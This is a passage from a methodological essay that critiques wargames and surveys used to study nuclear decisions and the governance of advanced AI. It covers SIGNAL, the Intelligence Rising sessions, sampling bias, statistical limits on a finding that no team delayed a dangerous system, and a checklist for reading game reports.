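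The same researchers also tested the question with a survey, in which respondents advised a leader about a foreign military base, then a cyberattack, then a nuclear threat. Here, tailored weapons did make nuclear use significantly more likely. Perhaps people are more careful when a rival can hit back, as in the game, than when they are answering a survey. But no two nuclear-armed powers have fought a nuclear war, so we can't tell which method was closer to the truth.

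The game's format probably caused some of the nuclear use. Players knew which round was the last and that nobody could retaliate after it. In the version without tailored weapons, leaving that round out reduces the share of games with nuclear use from 73 to 61 percent.

Even 61 percent is hard to reconcile with history, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but not in practice, and whether scenarios leave out the political difficulty of using them. Players of SIGNAL don't have to persuade a cabinet or live in the country afterwards. Similarly, the president in the example game can send soldiers into a data centre without facing the families of anyone they shoot. Players in both games probably take drastic action far more often than real leaders would, so differences between versions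 of a game deserve more attention than how often something happens.

Researchers accept these problems because a game can include things a survey can't. Reddie and Goldblum cite Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider's *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022) to show that wargames can capture a wide range of scenarios and conflict dynamics. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends experimental games for studying AI in nuclear decisions, and compares them to chess, where strict rules still allow plenty of creativity. The comparison fits SIGNAL, whose rules can be applied without a facilitator, but it fits a game about law less well, because the most important move may be one the rules don't mention.

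### Students and officials

Most experiments use students or paid volunteers because ministers have little time. Reddie and Goldblum compared games by how many players had worked in national security, had a degree or knew about nuclear issues, and found only negligible differences in nuclear use. They also cite a 2022 study by Kertzer that found little quantitative evidence of a gap between elites and other people. Green's thesis found that expertise didn't appear to affect forecast accuracy, although experts had expected it to.

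One result from SIGNAL doesn't fit. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds of someone using a large nuclear weapon by about 40 percent. This may be chance, because the researchers tested several traits in several ways, but the effect is too large to ignore. Working in national security is also very different from serving in a cabinet, so the study can't show how ministers would behave. Reddie (2024) still lists elite and non-elite players as a sampling issue in lecture slides on the method.

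On this evidence, students are reasonable substitutes when a game tests which of several known options people will choose, but they are much less suitable for discovering new options. A student playing the defence minister can decide whether to pass on an order, but an official might know that the order needs a second signature and could be delayed if the person who signs is away.

### Forty-three games or three facilitators

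Most claims about who gains power in AI games rest on the 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, and nearly all of the published counts are consistent. The appendix lists 43 games, 5 at conferences and 38 for existing groups. The three facilitators' totals add up to 54 because they ran ten of the games together. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report 22 paid and 17 free games among the 38, which adds up to 39. The appendix marks one conference game as paid, although the text calls all five unpaid, so the correct split is probably 21 paid and 17 free. This error doesn't affect any of the findings.

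The selection of games matters more. In 2023 the makers added a "policy tree" that reflected new research on how to govern advanced AI, and they left games with this tree out of the study, which kept the rules consistent. The study found that government players struggled to think of effective policies, but the tree might have helped them, so the finding applies to governments without good advice.

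The facilitators designed the game, ruled on what happened and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that this pushed stories in particular directions, and that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Even an honest facilitator who already thinks that AI races lead to war will find an attack on the leader more believable, rule that it succeeds, and later remember it as part of a pattern. Someone with no part in the game could check for this bias by reading a sample of the disputed moves without the outcomes and deciding which should have succeeded.

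The players came largely from the same circles. Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and all five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who were working, or training to work, on AI development or governance. Half of the 38 games for existing groups were for university courses, student groups and other training courses, and the list of client types has no category for governments.

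This bias probably explains why somebody championed safety in almost every game, which makes that finding weaker evidence. But it strengthens the finding that no team postponed a dangerous system at the end of a game, because players who worry about AI should be unusually willing to postpone one.

The games' portrayal of the Chinese leadership deserves little confidence. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China, and 8 were online. The facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president, and Chinese leaders are probably harder for them to play. To test the finding that China was careful about AI safety, designers could run half of the games with people who have worked with Chinese officials in the role.

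Because the facilitators kept comparing notes, the games weren't fully independent, which affects how much anyone can conclude from the fact that no team delayed. If n independent games pass without a single delay, the highest true rate of delay that is still reasonably consistent with this, at 95 percent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate of delays were above about 7 percent, a run of 43 games without a delay would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

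| What a reader accepts as separate evidence | n | Highest plausible rate of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every game | 43 | 7% |
| Only games with a record form | 17 | 16% |
| All games, allowing for some similarity under the same facilitator | about 12 | 22% |
| Only the three facilitators | 3 | 63% |

The third row assumes a correlation of 0.2 between games with the same facilitator, so each facilitator's roughly 14 games count as about four independent ones. The last row is too pessimistic because different people made the decision each time, but the first is too optimistic. Facilitators offered the choice in "almost all" games, which raises all the figures slightly.

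A limit of around 20 percent seems fair, and it still means that delay was uncommon. But it applies to people playing this game, and we can't infer from it how often chief executives, who have shareholders, lawyers and children to consider, would delay.

### How many sessions a policy test needs

The designers of the example game want to know whether a freeze on replacing soldiers, starting on the day the company sues, would protect the courts. They expect the freeze to cut successful seizures from 60 percent of sessions to 30 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall that large, they need about 42 sessions with the freeze and 42 without it. Those 84 sessions would take 672 players and 294 hours. By comparison, the 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost four years. If the freeze cut seizures only to 45 percent, the designers would need about 173 sessions of each version.

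With five sessions of each version, the designers would detect the larger fall only about 8 percent of the time. When they missed it, they might wrongly report that the freeze doesn't work. Small trials are still good for finding confusing rules and unexpected moves, so the designers should run them for that purpose and publish no success rates.

The designers could test a single decision in only a few days, with an eighth as many people as the full game needs. Each of 84 people would play the defence minister alone and say whether she obeys an order to replace the soldiers, and half would be told about the freeze. But SIGNAL and its survey produced different results for the same weapons, so the designers would still have to test a promising result in the full game.

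In the full game, a coin toss should decide which version each group plays, and every facilitator should run both. A facilitator who always favours the government will then do so in both versions, and much of the effect will cancel out. The bias won't cancel out if the facilitator hopes the freeze will work and rules more generously when it is in force. Fixed rules for the important moves would reduce that risk.

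The designers also have to decide what happens when the president ignores the freeze. If the army always respects it under the rules, 84 sessions will show only that a freeze works when everybody obeys it, which was already clear. A more useful test would let the players running the army and the company decide whether to obey, or repeat the comparison with a less obedient army. Evidence about how real officials respond to such orders has to come from outside the game.

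### A checklist for reading a game report

Many games leave readers with very little to check. ARI's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready*, a brief from an American advocacy group, complains that results from American defence games go unrecorded or unshared, and that the department requires no standard report of insights, costs or outcomes. It warns of "negative learning", in which players take away wrong lessons from an imperfect exercise. A reader who does have a report can ask five questions:

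- Are the rules published, including the odds? Without them, a reader can't tell whether the president won because the players made mistakes or because the designers gave him a 58 percent chance.
- Did somebody log the rulings during play? SIGNAL's software recorded every move. Intelligence Rising relied partly on memory, and its patterns should carry less weight for that reason.
- Did the designers vary the rules? If a result disappears when the court is one turn faster, the report should say so. A report based on a single set of rules can show that something might happen, but not what caused it.
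- Does the report describe the players? It should say how they were recruited, what they knew, whether they had played before, and who was missing. The reader can then work out which way any bias runs, as with the worried players who still didn't delay.
- Did the designers write down their predictions before play? If they predicted that the freeze would cut seizures from 60 to 30 percent and the figure was 50, the prediction failed. Without the written prediction, the same result could appear in the report as an encouraging trend.
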